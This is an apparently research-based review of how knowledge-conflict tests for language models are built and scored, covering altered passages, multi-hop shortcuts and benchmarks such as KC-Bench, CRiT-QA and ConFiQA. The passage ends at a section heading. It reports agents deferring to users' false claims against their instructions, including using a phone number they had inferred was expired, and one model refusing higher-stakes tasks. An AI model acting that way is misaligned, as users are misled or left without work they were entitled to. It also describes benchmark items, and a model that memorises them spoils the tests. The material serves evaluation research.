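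In a second experiment, the models had to help a user with a task involving a document. One document recommended the wrong emergency procedure for a stab wound to the chest. In the low-stakes version, the user wanted help expanding personal study notes. In the high-stakes version, the user wanted to update an emergency department's protocol. Luo and colleagues wrote each document as a casual post, a short article and a formal paper, and had another model judge the replies.

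Only Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were less willing to do the high-stakes tasks than the low-stakes ones. Sonnet tended to refuse, while GPT-5.4 more often did the task and corrected the error. The more plausible a document was, the less often models flagged it, from nearly 100% of the time for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible. Users therefore got the fewest warnings about the errors they were least likely to spot. The five tested models supplied the plausibility ratings, and no experts checked them.

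Luo and colleagues used no system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), so these results describe what models do without guidance. The researchers leave open how much better instructions would help.

### Agents that act on false claims

An agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, can do more damage by accepting a false claim, because it may act before anyone reads its answer. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KC-Bench*, tested nine models on 238 such tasks in September 2026. Another model played the user. The tasks fall into three groups:

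- **World knowledge (71 tasks):** the user states something false, such as that sushi comes from Korea, and asks for an import tariff based on it.
- **Retail (93 tasks):** the user's email address matches a customer record but the name does not.
- **Personal assistant (74 tasks):** the agent's records contain an old and a current entry, and the user asks for the old one.

Only the first group resembles an altered-passage test, since the others involve conflicts between the user and a database or between records. In all three groups, the agent's instructions described what to do, and for world knowledge the agent had to correct false claims before using a tool. To succeed, an agent had to point out the conflict without revealing or changing protected data. The table gives success rates for six of the models after human checking.

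| Model | World knowledge | Retail | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.6% | 38.0% | 67.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53.5% | 62.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.1% | 73.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.9% | 50.5% | 62.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.5% | 11.8% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% | 50.5% | 79.7% |

Most agents calculated the sushi tariff as if Korea were the country of origin. The best model succeeded on only seven of 27 tasks about the birthplaces of historical figures. The agents began to reason correctly only when the simulated user sounded less sure of the false claim. Lyu and colleagues infer that the agents knew the facts but initially went along with the user. This is plausible, although they don't report asking the agents about the birthplaces separately.

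In one personal assistant task, some agents correctly worked out that a phone number had expired, but when the user insisted on it, models including GPT-5.1 gave in and used it. These models had already made the right inference, so their mistake was in choosing which source to act on. Lyu and colleagues ran each task only once, in a simulated setting, and don't claim to know what in the models' training causes this behaviour.

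KC-Bench also shows that agents often didn't correct false claims even when instructed to. Because the instructions were clear, going along with the user was a failure rather than a reasonable interpretation of the task.

### Wording an interpretable prompt

The prompt for an altered-passage test has to say which source settles the answer, and what to do when that source looks wrong. One prompt in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) does both. It tells the model to use only the information in the context, "even if it appears incorrect or implausible". A fuller version might read:

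> Answer the question according to the passage, even if the passage contradicts what you know. Do not use outside knowledge to replace anything stated in it. If the passage does not contain enough information, answer "not stated". You may comment on errors in the passage, but write only your final answer on the last line.

"According to the passage" makes this a question about the text, so giving the passage's answer is not a false claim about the world. The last sentence lets the model mention the conflict without confusing the scorer, who reads only the final line. The "not stated" option is for missing information, not for doubts about accuracy. Lai and Huang's Verify prompt, which asked models to judge reliability, cut GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model declined to answer.

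The evaluator should use exactly the same prompt for the original and altered passages. If the prompt included "even if the passage contradicts what you know" only with altered passages, it would reveal which passages were false and make the test more like a "what if" question.

More forceful wording doesn't reliably help. *Task Matters* compared "based only on" with stronger wording such as "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" on a mix of tasks, some of which required the model to use its memory instead of the passage. The stronger wording raised Mistral-7B's average score from 46.5% to 49.5% but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 44.5% to 30.8%.

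Even a clear instruction doesn't remove the influence of memory. In the same study, GPT-5.2 was told to answer only from the passage, but its accuracy was still about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than when the two agreed. It was no more reliable when told to ignore the passage, scoring 89.2% with passages that agreed with its memory and 33.7% with ones that plausibly contradicted it. If the prompt clearly tells the model to use the passage, an answer from memory is a failure, but the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model misread the passage or disregarded the instruction.

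A second run can help tell these apart. The evaluator keeps the altered passage and the question but asks for the real-world answer. If the model answers "South America" when asked about the passage and "Europe" when asked about the world, it can find both answers and choose between them as instructed. If it answers "Europe" both times, the evaluator can try other wordings and worked examples with altered passages. If one of them produces "South America", the model could read the passage. If none does, misreading becomes more likely, though a very strong preference for memory would produce the same answers.

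Some evaluators will want to know what a model does without instructions about which source to trust, as often happens in ordinary use. They should leave those instructions out and report the score as a measure of which source the model chooses, not how well it reasons.

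## Copying the altered fact versus reasoning from it

The fifth premise is that a model cannot reach the passage answer by copying. The altered Kyiv passage doesn't satisfy this premise. It names only one continent, South America, so a program could get the item right just by searching the text for a continent.

Some small models seem to do something close to this. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) examined how models such as GPT-2 complete a sentence after reading a false version of it. For example, the prompt might claim that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then repeat the sentence without its last word. The model can copy "Indonesian" or recall "English". The study traced the choice to a few attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. Some heads favoured the false answer by making the false word more likely, and others favoured the true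 answer by making the false word less likely. Both groups drew mainly on the false word. Disabling two of the heads that made it less likely cut GPT-2's true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated these experiments and added prompts that contained true statements. The same heads also suppressed the true word, so they seem to suppress copying in general rather than detect falsehoods. Whether these models answered from the passage or from memory therefore depended largely on whether they copied a word. Current models are far more capable and may do more than this, but a single-hop item can't show whether they do.

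### Shortcuts that survive a second hop

A second hop makes copying harder but doesn't rule it out. In the Bobby Moore item, the passage answer, "Željko Komšić", still appears in the altered passage. If he is the only head of state there, a model can choose him because the question asks for a head of state, without looking up Moore's citizenship.

A model can sometimes answer a multi-hop question correctly from a single paragraph, without completing every hop. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a question about which county Mark Dismore's birthplace is in. A model read a paragraph that described the city of Greenfield as the seat of Hancock County, Indiana, and correctly answered "Hancock County". When asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable. It had matched the word "county" and skipped the first hop, which was to identify his birthplace.

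*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), which classifies how reasoning models go wrong on multi-hop questions, has a category for cases where the model takes fewer hops than the question requires, gets each of them right and still reaches the correct answer. A score based only on final answers can't distinguish these cases from a complete chain of reasoning.

A test can prevent this shortcut by including a rival answer that only the skipped hop can rule out. Suppose two passages both state that Charles III is the head of state of the United Kingdom and that Donald Trump is the head of state of the United States. They differ only in whether Moore is a British or an American citizen. A model that ignores Moore's citizenship has no reason to change its answer between the passages. Under paired scoring, it scores 0% if it always picks the same name and 25% on average if it picks at random.

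### Altered chains and false trails in CRiT-QA

Yun and colleagues built CRiT-QA from MuSiQue, whose multi-hop questions come with sub-questions and their answers. A language model turned each set of sub-questions into a chain of triples and replaced every object with an invented one. It kept the original question and relations, and rewrote the supporting paragraphs to fit the new chain.

The language model also wrote one distractor chain for each hop. Each distractor chain departs from the correct chain at that hop and leads to a wrong answer of the same type. The table shows these rules applied to one of the MuSiQue questions that Yun and colleagues quote, "Who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*?" The altered and distractor names are made up for this illustration.

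| Chain | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | *UHF*, distributed by, Orion Pictures | Orion Pictures, founded by, Mike Medavoy |
| Altered | *UHF*, distributed by, Halden Films | Halden Films, founded by, Ruth Ostrow |
| Distractor from the first hop | *UHF*, advertised by, Corvane Media | Corvane Media, managed by, Paul Lindqvist |
| Distractor from the second hop | *UHF*, distributed by, Halden Films | Halden Films, advised by, Tomas Reyne |

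A search for a person now finds three candidates, so matching by type no longer works. But the rules also require the distractors to use different relations from the correct chain, which leaves another shortcut. Only Ruth Ostrow "founded" anything, so a model could find her without checking who distributed the film. A better distractor would be "Paul Lindqvist founded Corvane Media." The model would then have to use the first hop to choose between the two founders.

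The table shows exact-match scores for six of the ten models tested, all from 2025 or earlier. Yun and colleagues told the models to answer only from the text.

| Model | MuSiQue | CRiT-QA, all | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 59.08 | 44.27 | 44.89 | 45.13 | 40.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.86 | 40.25 | 43.52 | 39.74 | 31.11 |
| GPT-4o | 47.66 | 39.59 | 43.84 | 36.71 | 31.85 |
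| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.37 | 30.02 | 32.16 | 29.87 | 23.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.96 | 19.30 | 22.80 | 16.97 | 12.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24.74 | 16.94 | 20.88 | 15.53 | 7.41 |

If every distractor chain ends in a different name, two-, three- and four-hop questions have three, four and five possible endings, so a random guess would be right 33%, 25% and 20% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro beats this by 12 points on two-hop questions and by 21 on four-hop questions, so choosing a name of the right type can't explain its score. The two smallest models in the table score below the guessing rate throughout, but this doesn't prove that they were guessing, since exact match also rejects correct answers with extra words.

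All six models did worst on four-hop questions, but these questions also have the most distractors. Yun and colleagues don't give scores by number of hops for the original passages, so readers can't use the table to separate the effect of a longer chain from the effects of the altered facts or the distractors.

#### What each change cost

To measure the effect of each change, Yun and colleagues tested two models with four versions of the text.

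| Text supplied | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original supporting paragraphs | 59.08 | 34.96 |
| Altered paragraphs | 50.86 | 24.77 |
| Altered paragraphs and distractors | 47.74 | 19.30 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The models scored zero without the text, which confirms that they couldn't recall or guess the invented answers. When the facts were altered, Gemini's score fell by about 8 points and Qwen's by about 10. Yun and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of overriding memorised knowledge, but they don't report how often the models gave the memorised answer. The rewriting also changed the sentences around the names, so part of the drop may have come from the new wording.

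Gemini's score with distractors is 47.74 here but 44.27 in the main results. The second figure is probably right, because weighting Gemini's scores on two-hop, three-hop and four-hop questions by the number of each in MuSiQue's validation set (1,252, 760 and 405) gives exactly 44.27. If so, distractors lowered Gemini's score by 6.59 points instead of 3.12, nearly as much as altering the facts did.

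The match also suggests that CRiT-QA uses all 2,417 validation questions, so the original and altered versions probably share the same questions. It's less clear that they are comparable in other ways. Yun and colleagues describe the first row as using only the supporting paragraphs, yet both of its scores are identical to the models' ordinary MuSiQue scores. MuSiQue normally supplies twenty paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. If the models read all twenty in the original version, they had more text to search than in the altered version, and altering the facts probably lowers scores by more than the table shows.

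### Answers that are not in the passage

A stricter way to prevent copying is to leave the answer out of the text, so that the model has to combine the altered fact with something it remembers. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Untangle the KNOT*, did this with passages that contradict one stored fact. One passage says that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami, while the models remembered him at Barcelona. Their questions have three levels:

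- **Extraction:** the answer is in the passage, as when the question asks which club Messi plays for.
- **Explicit reasoning:** the question spells out the steps, such as finding Messi's club and then its league. The passage gives the club, and the model has to remember the league.
- **Implicit reasoning:** the model has to work out the steps itself, for example to infer where Messi lives from where his club is.

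The better models of the time did well on extraction but much worse on both kinds of reasoning. On implicit questions, larger models tended to skip the altered fact and recall an answer directly. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) later tested 11 models on the reasoning questions. The models scored 44.5% to 67.1% on the explicit questions and 15.8% to 26.5% on the implicit ones.

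A high score on extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason from the altered fact. But a low score on the other questions doesn't always mean that the inference failed. A model might correctly take "Inter Miami" from the passage without knowing which league the club plays in. The evaluator can check whether the model knows that fact by asking about it separately.

#### When ignoring memory is also wrong

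Yamin and colleagues used suppositions to study the same combination. Their Eiffel Tower example shows that a question can require memory even when a model could copy the answer from the supposition. The table compares this example with two of their others.

| Supposition | Question | Correct answer | Copying the new location | Ignoring the supposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in Italy | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy | Italy | France |
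| Paris is in Spain | What language do people speak in Paris? | Spanish | Spain | French |
| New York is in Canada | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | France | Canada | France |

A model that always copies the new location gets only the Italian question right, and one that always ignores the supposition gets only the Canadian question right. To get all three right, a model has to work out whether the supposition matters and what follows from it.

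Yamin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on an invented network of facts, then trained it further on equal numbers of these three kinds of question. The model quickly learned to repeat the name in the supposition. This worked for questions like the Italian one, but it never did well when the supposition was irrelevant. When the researchers included such questions from the start of training, accuracy approached 100% on all three kinds. A model of this type can therefore learn when to use a supposition, but further training on correct answers may teach it to copy instead.

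They also gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would score 50%. The supposition had one of four relationships to what the models knew:

- **It agreed with a known fact.** The models were told that heavy rain causes flooding, then asked whether it damages infrastructure. Accuracy was between 90% and 100%.
- **It added a fact.** The models were told that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, then asked whether it improves his health. Accuracy was 60–75%.
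- **It contradicted a known fact.** The models were told that heavy rain makes deserts expand, then asked whether it helps cacti grow. This is where accuracy fell to nearly 50%.
- **It was irrelevant.** The models were told that fatty food causes heart attacks, then asked whether heavy rain causes flooding. Accuracy was high, and nearly perfect for GPT-5.

The new fact in the Timmy question contradicts little that the models had memorised, yet they still often failed to connect it with the remembered fact that vegetables are healthy. Conflict with memory therefore can't be the only source of difficulty. Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on questions like this one to about 90%, but helped only slightly when the supposition contradicted a known fact.

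### Arguments with unbelievable conclusions

Logical arguments prevent copying in another way, because the model must judge whether the conclusion follows. An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, even if the premises are actually false. A model could still take a shortcut by accepting conclusions that agree with what it learned in training and rejecting the others. The table shows the results of this shortcut on four simple arguments.

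| Argument | Valid? | Conclusion true? | Judging by belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Siamese are cats, and all cats are felines, so all Siamese are felines. | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| All felines are cats, and all cats are Siamese, so all felines are Siamese. | Yes | No | Wrong |
| All Siamese are felines, and all cats are felines, so all Siamese are cats. | No | Yes | Wrong |
| All Siamese are felines, and all cats are felines, so all cats are Siamese. | No | No | Correct |

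If a test has equal numbers of all four kinds, a model that judges by belief will score 50%, the same as guessing. Joishy and colleagues balanced their CounterLogic test this way. It has 1,800 arguments based on nine rules of inference and on categories such as Siamese, cats and felines.

Their main finding is that 11 models averaged 72% on arguments whose conclusions matched common knowledge and 58% on those whose conclusions contradicted it. This 14-point gap is an average over CounterLogic and five other datasets, and for four of those the researchers used the models' own judgements of which conclusions were believable. The gap also covers only valid arguments. A model that answers "yes" more readily when a conclusion is believable will score higher on valid arguments with believable conclusions, even if it reasons no better about them, and lower on invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

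The 11 models averaged about 76% on CounterLogic's valid arguments with believable conclusions and 71% on those with unbelievable ones, a gap of about 4 points. The gap was largest, at 27 points, on an older set of syllogisms (short arguments like those in the table). The gap also varied greatly between models. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 87.9% of valid syllogisms with believable conclusions but only 28.0% of those with unbelievable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, scored 89.7% on both.

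Joishy and colleagues also replaced words such as "cat" with random letters, so that the models had no beliefs about the conclusion. Accuracy on these arguments was between that on the believable and unbelievable versions. Common knowledge therefore seems both to help when it agrees with the logic and to hurt when it doesn't. Without the meaningless version, an evaluator would see only the gap between the other two and might attribute all of it to interference from memory.

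Much of that interference was avoidable. When the researchers asked models whether the conclusion was true, then asked in a second message whether it followed from the premises, the average gap halved to 7 points. GPT-4o accepted 99.8% of valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, up from 76.1%. Its accuracy on the whole set, which includes invalid syllogisms, rose from 86.8% to 99.7%, so it wasn't simply accepting more syllogisms. GPT-4o could evidently make these inferences already. Asking both questions in one message brought no improvement.

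According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), the organisers of a 2026 competition compare accuracy across the same four groups and reduce a system's overall score if its accuracy depends on how plausible the arguments are.

Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, changed the premises so that the right answer changed too. They inserted a "not" into an argument, for instance to make men immortal, and average accuracy fell by 12–13 points. It fell even when the models only translated the argument into logical notation and left the deduction to a theorem prover. Because a theorem prover applies the rules of logic exactly, the extra mistakes in that case must have come from the translation.

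The size of the drop is less certain. The correct answer was "no" for 340 of the 520 original questions but for only half of the altered ones. The accuracy of a model that always answered "no" would fall from 65% to 50%, so some of the drop may come from the changed mix of answers.

### Copying from the model's own reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them another text to copy from. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* tested how strongly this text, called a reasoning trace, influences the final answer. For each question, a model wrote one trace from the original passage and another from the altered passage. The researchers then swapped the passages, so that each trace appeared with a passage that supported a different answer.

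The model gave its final answer in two setups. In "continuation", the trace appeared after the passage as the model's own thinking, and the model answered immediately. In a "separate call", the model received a new request containing the trace followed by the passage. The table shows how often the answer matched the passage instead of the trace.

| Model | HotpotQA, continuation | HotpotQA, separate call | MuSiQue, continuation | MuSiQue, separate call |
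|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 10.7% | 40.7% |

With continuation, the models usually repeated the trace's conclusion, even when the trace contained the invented answer and the passage contained the real one. Memory can't explain this, because the invented answer contradicted both the passage and anything they remembered. In this setup, gpt-oss-20b gave the trace's answer to 61.7% of the HotpotQA questions.

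When the researchers put the trace after the passage in the separate call, Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B followed the passage much less often. This change in order alone accounted for 60–91% of the difference between the two methods for those models, but a smaller share for gpt-oss-20b.

The models seem to have relied mainly on the end of the trace. In a related experiment with ordinary questions, two Qwen3 models did almost as well with only the last line of their reasoning as with all of it. Removing that line lowered their scores by 2.9 to 8.5 points.

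When Qwen3-14B was continuing an old trace, telling it to check the trace against the passage didn't help. It followed the passage 12.9% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 14.1% without the instruction. When it instead reasoned afresh from the current passage, with the old trace labelled as possibly outdated notes, it followed the passage 86.6% of the time, so it could usually work out the right answer.

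In an ordinary altered-passage test, the model writes its trace from the passage it is being tested on, so copying the trace's conclusion into the answer is harmless because any inference has already happened. But the evaluator should start a new conversation for each version of the passage. If a model reads the altered passage after reasoning about the original, it may give the memory answer by copying its earlier conclusion, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute that answer to the model's training.

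### What an item needs before a right answer counts as inference

A correct answer is evidence of inference only if the available shortcuts would usually have led to a different one. For a multi-hop item, this means:

1. The passage contains at least one rival answer of the same type, linked to its subject by the same final relation. If the question asks who founded a company, the passage should name the founders of at least two.
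2. Changing an early fact, such as Moore's citizenship, changes the correct answer while the sentences containing the possible answers stay the same.
3. No single paragraph is enough. The evaluator can remove each supporting paragraph in turn and check that accuracy falls to about the guessing rate.
4. If the answer depends on a remembered fact, the model can state that fact when asked separately.

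Some items should have a correct answer that differs from the altered name, and in others the altered fact should be irrelevant, so that a model can't succeed by always copying it. If the questions ask whether an argument is valid, the set needs equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, with each group split evenly between believable and unbelievable conclusions.

A single right answer may be a lucky guess. If each passage contains three equally plausible names, a model that guesses will get both versions of a pair right one time in nine, or about 11%. The evaluator should therefore compare the paired score with that rate instead of zero.

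## One altered fact versus several

Changing several facts at once can make an altered-passage test harder, because it gives a model more chances to fall back on its memory. If the model follows each altered fact 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow both of two facts 81% of the time and all of four facts 66% of the time. If it relies on the passage instead of its memory, extra alterations should make little difference.

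Other explanations predict other patterns, so it helps to count all three classes of answer.

| What the model does as conflicts increase | Passage answers | Memory answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the passage throughout | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Chooses between passage and memory at each altered fact | Fall | Steady or fall | Rise |
| Stops trusting the passage as a whole | Fall | Rise | Steady |
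| Treats the passage as fiction and plays along | Rise | Fall | Steady |

A long chain of facts can also produce fewer passage answers and more "other" answers because it is hard to follow. An evaluator therefore has to keep the number of hops constant while changing the number of conflicts, or compare the drops in score on original and altered passages.

### ConFiQA's three sets

In ConFiQA, only the comparison between the multi-hop set with one altered fact (MR) and the multi-conflict set (MC) isolates the effect of conflicts. Both sets are split equally among two-, three- and four-hop questions, but the number of conflicts rises from one in MR to an average of three in MC. The single-hop set (QA) has one conflict per question, like MR, but MR has more hops and longer passages, because each fact comes with a description of about 100 words.

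The table shows Bi and colleagues' results for models available in 2024. Each cell gives the percentages of passage, memory and other answers, in that order. The last figure is 100% minus the two published rates.

| Model | QA (one hop, one conflict) | MR (2–4 hops, one conflict) | MC (2–4 hops, 2–4 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 / 25.6 / 12.9 | 45.4 / 26.8 / 27.8 | 38.8 / 24.7 / 36.5 |
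| Llama-2-13B | 55.3 / 29.0 / 15.7 | 43.0 / 33.7 / 23.3 | 35.3 / 28.0 / 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 / 40.5 / 20.2 | 21.7 / 37.9 / 40.4 | 14.1 / 29.8 / 56.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 / 44.3 / 19.9 | 30.6 / 44.1 / 25.3 | 21.7 / 33.4 / 44.9 |
| GPT-4 | 32.6 / 38.3 / 29.1 | 20.3 / 45.3 / 34.4 | 8.7 / 32.3 / 59.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.4 / 48.3 / 24.3 | 17.3 / 41.3 / 41.4 | 21.1 / 52.3 / 26.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 / 43.3 / 32.7 | 21.7 / 48.7 / 29.6 | 10.0 / 43.7 / 46.3 |
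| GPT-4o | 12.1 / 56.7 / 31.2 | 8.1 / 48.6 / 43.3 | 1.6 / 30.3 / 68.1 |

Adding hops lowered the share of answers that followed the passage for all eight models, by an average of 10 percentage points. Adding conflicts lowered it by another 7 points on average, though not for Gemini. From MR to MC, the share fell by about the same amount for Llama-2-7B (6.6 points) and GPT-4o (6.5 points), but that was only about a seventh of Llama-2-7B's passage-based answers, compared with four fifths of GPT-4o's.

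Every model except Gemini also gave fewer memory answers on MC than on MR. We would expect more memory answers if the extra conflicts had made these models stop relying on the passage. Instead, their "other" answers rose by 9 to 25 points. The memorisation ratio doesn't show this. GPT-4o's ratio rose from 85.9% to 94.8%, which looks like greater reliance on memory, but its memory answers fell from 48.6% to 30.3%.

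Gemini gave more passage answers and more memory answers on MC than on MR, which fits none of the four patterns. Several of the published rates for commercial models are consistent with samples of about 300 questions. With a sample that small, the 3.8-point rise in Gemini's passage answers could be due to chance, but the 15-point fall in its "other" answers would be harder to explain that way.

Some of the drop from MR to MC may come from flaws in the altered passages. Each replacement can break a sentence or leave the original name in the text, and MC has about three times as many replacements. Bi and colleagues give no scores for the original passages or for human readers, either of which would help show how much harder the MC questions are to answer from the text.

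#### Newer models

The 2024 figures are a poor guide to how often current models rely on memory. *OCC-RAG* (Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues, 2026) reports a memorisation score of 8.2 on ConFiQA for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small general-purpose model, and 5.2 for a model of the same size that the team trained to answer from supplied passages. The lowest ratio in the 2024 results was 29.4%. The newer models' small size may explain part of the difference, because a model that knows fewer facts has fewer conflicts. The newer figures don't separate the three sets, so they don't show whether several conflicts are still harder than one.

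Noonan and colleagues varied the number of altered MR questions in their shared database (none, 100 or 356). Each altered question still had only one conflict, so their experiment tests how a system handles edits to its database, not several conflicts in one question.

### Following the passage part of the way

In the Bobby Moore question, a model can use the altered fact that Moore is American but still name the real president, Joe Biden or (for a newer model) Donald Trump. Its answer then matches neither the passage answer nor the memory answer, because it used one altered fact but not the other.

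The same behaviour earns full credit on some MR questions. In the *Gully Boy* question, only the film's country is altered, so a model can take the country from the passage and the currency from memory and still give the passage answer. If a model always took the first fact from the passage and the rest from memory, it would give the passage answer to every MR question whose first fact is altered, but to almost no MC questions. A model's score can therefore drop from MR to MC even if it behaves the same way on both sets.

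#### How ConFiQA scores a mixed answer

Bi and colleagues print only two answers for the Bobby Moore question, Charles III and Željko Komšić. *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve* (2025), which also used ConFiQA, describes the correct answer to each question as a single name with its aliases. "Joe Biden" matches neither answer, so it should count as "other".

The record also lists an "original path", which pairs Moore's British citizenship with Joe Biden as the American head of state. If a scoring program took the original answer from the end of that path, it would count "Joe Biden" as a memory answer. Anyone reusing the dataset should test the scorer on a few mixed answers before interpreting its totals.

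#### How much of the rise comes from mixing

If a model rejects the first altered fact in a chain, it may never use the others. A model that treats Moore as British will look for the British head of state, so the passage's false claim about the American president is irrelevant. Mixing should therefore turn passage answers into "other" answers while leaving memory answers roughly unchanged.

Llama-2-7B comes close to this pattern. Between MR and MC, its passage answers fell by 6.6 points, its memory answers fell by only 2.1, and its "other" answers rose by 8.7. But it mixed sources less than it would have if it had treated each fact independently. On MR, passage answers made up 63% of its passage and memory answers combined. If it had followed the passage at that rate for each of the two, three or four facts separately, it would have given passage answers to only about 19% of the MC questions,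 but it gave them to 38.8%. Once it had followed one altered fact, it probably tended to follow the rest. Some passages may also have been more likely to be followed than others, which would also raise the total.

GPT-4o fits less well. Its "other" answers rose by 25 points, but its passage answers fell by only 6.5, so most of the rise corresponds to a fall in memory answers. There are at least two possible reasons:

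- **The position of the altered fact.** In MR, the altered fact is chosen at random, so it comes first in only about 36% of questions. In MC, the first fact is always altered. If GPT-4o accepts a false nationality more readily than a false president, it will leave the true chain more often in MC and end up with more mixed answers.
- **Refusals and corrections.** A reply that points out the passage's mistakes without naming Charles III also counts as an "other" answer. A passage with several obvious errors may attract more such replies.

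An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by examining individual replies, but not from the totals alone. The evaluator can list the mixed answers in advance by following the altered chain up to each possible switching point, then using the true facts for the remaining hops. A two-hop chain has one such answer and a four-hop chain has up to three. The evaluator can then count mixed answers separately from refusals and unrelated names. An item is unsuitable for this purpose if a mixed answer matches the passage answer or the memory answer.

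#### Conflicts and hops after training

Bi and colleagues used preference training to make models follow passages. The table shows the percentage-point drop in each model's passage answers at each step, before and after that training.

| Model | QA to MR, before | QA to MR, after | MR to MC, before | MR to MC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 16.1 | 38.0 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.6 | 29.9 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
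| Llama-3-8B | 5.2 | 15.1 | 8.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.3 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 6.3 |

After training, adding conflicts lowered every model's score by less than before, while going from one hop to several lowered scores by more. We would expect this if extra conflicts mainly make it harder to keep choosing the passage, and extra hops mainly make the inference harder. The larger drops from QA to MR also have a simpler cause, which is that the trained models scored much higher on single-hop questions, so their scores could fall further. As with the single-hop results, the models may also have learned the test's format.

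#### A cleaner comparison

A better test would keep the question the same and alter one, two, three and then four of the facts needed to answer it. This is difficult when the facts form a chain, because changing an early fact changes every step after it. A question that combines separate facts avoids the problem.

For example, an evaluator could write a passage about Kyiv, Rome, Paris and Madrid, and ask how many of them it places in Europe. Each version would move a different number of the cities to South America. If the passage moves three cities, the passage answer is "one" and the memory answer is "four". A reply of "two" or "three" suggests that the model followed only some of the altered facts. The original passage would show how often the model miscounts, and varying which cities move would show whether some locations are harder to override.

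Tighidet and colleagues also varied how much of a passage they changed, although they replaced familiar details with fictitious ones.

### Several true updates

*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) introduces TRACK, a test in which models receive true facts they lack instead of false ones. It has 500 questions about Wikidata facts, 500 programming tasks and 500 mathematics problems, each needing about four to five facts. One Wikidata question is where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. A model that still names Rishi Sunak as prime minister will start from the wrong person.

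TRACK works in two stages. In the probing stage, a model answers a separate question about each fact ten times. It counts as knowing the fact if the correct answer is the most frequent one. In the injection stage, the model tries the full question, first without help and then with the facts it didn't know. Feng and colleagues use three measures:

- **Answer pass:** the final answer is correct.
- **Full knowledge entailment:** the model's written reasoning supports every fact needed for the solution.
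- **Holistic pass:** both of the above are true.

The last two measures help catch lucky answers. For instance, a model might name a former president and still give the right birthplace for the president's spouse, because both presidents' spouses were born in the same place. But these measures also penalise a model that correctly uses a fact without writing it down. When Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length on the Wikidata questions, 51.2% of its answers were correct but only 6.4% earned a holistic pass. Lucky answers and omitted steps could both contribute to this gap.

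#### When more facts make the task harder

Feng and colleagues also pooled the missing facts from 10, 100 or all 500 questions and gave a model the whole pool with each question. The table shows holistic pass rates on the Wikidata questions, with the facts added to the prompt.

| Model | No facts supplied | Facts for this question | Pool from 10 questions | Pool from 100 questions | Pool from 500 questions |
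|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.5% | 83.6% | 59.3% | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3% | 77.7% | 62.3% | 57.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with longer reasoning | – | 73.6% | 45.6% | 24.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 12.5% | 13.1% | 12.2% | 12.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| o4-mini | – | 79.6% | 80.3% | 77.5% | 78.2% |

The larger pools greatly reduced the Qwen models' performance but had almost no effect on GPT-4.1-mini or o4-mini. This isn't good evidence that more conflicts make reasoning harder, because nearly all of the additional facts that contradict the model's memory belong to other questions. They are distractors, and each question still depends on the same few updates. To separate the effect of conflict from that of pool size, an evaluator could fill a pool of the same size with unrelated facts that the model already knows.

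Feng and colleagues also conclude that supplying facts can make a model do worse than supplying none. When they simply added the needed facts to the prompt, the losses were small. On the programming tasks, for example, Llama-3.2-1B's holistic pass rate fell from 5.7% to 4.1%, a drop within the margin of error.

The clear losses occurred with methods that changed more than the information supplied. On the mathematics problems, when Qwen3-1.7B received the missing facts and also reasoned at length, its holistic pass rate fell from 48.3% to 7.1%, although its share of correct answers rose from 58.6% to 75.6%. The pass rate fell because the model's reasoning didn't support all the required facts, but the comparison doesn't show whether the supplied facts or the longer reasoning caused the drop.

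#### Where the reasoning failed

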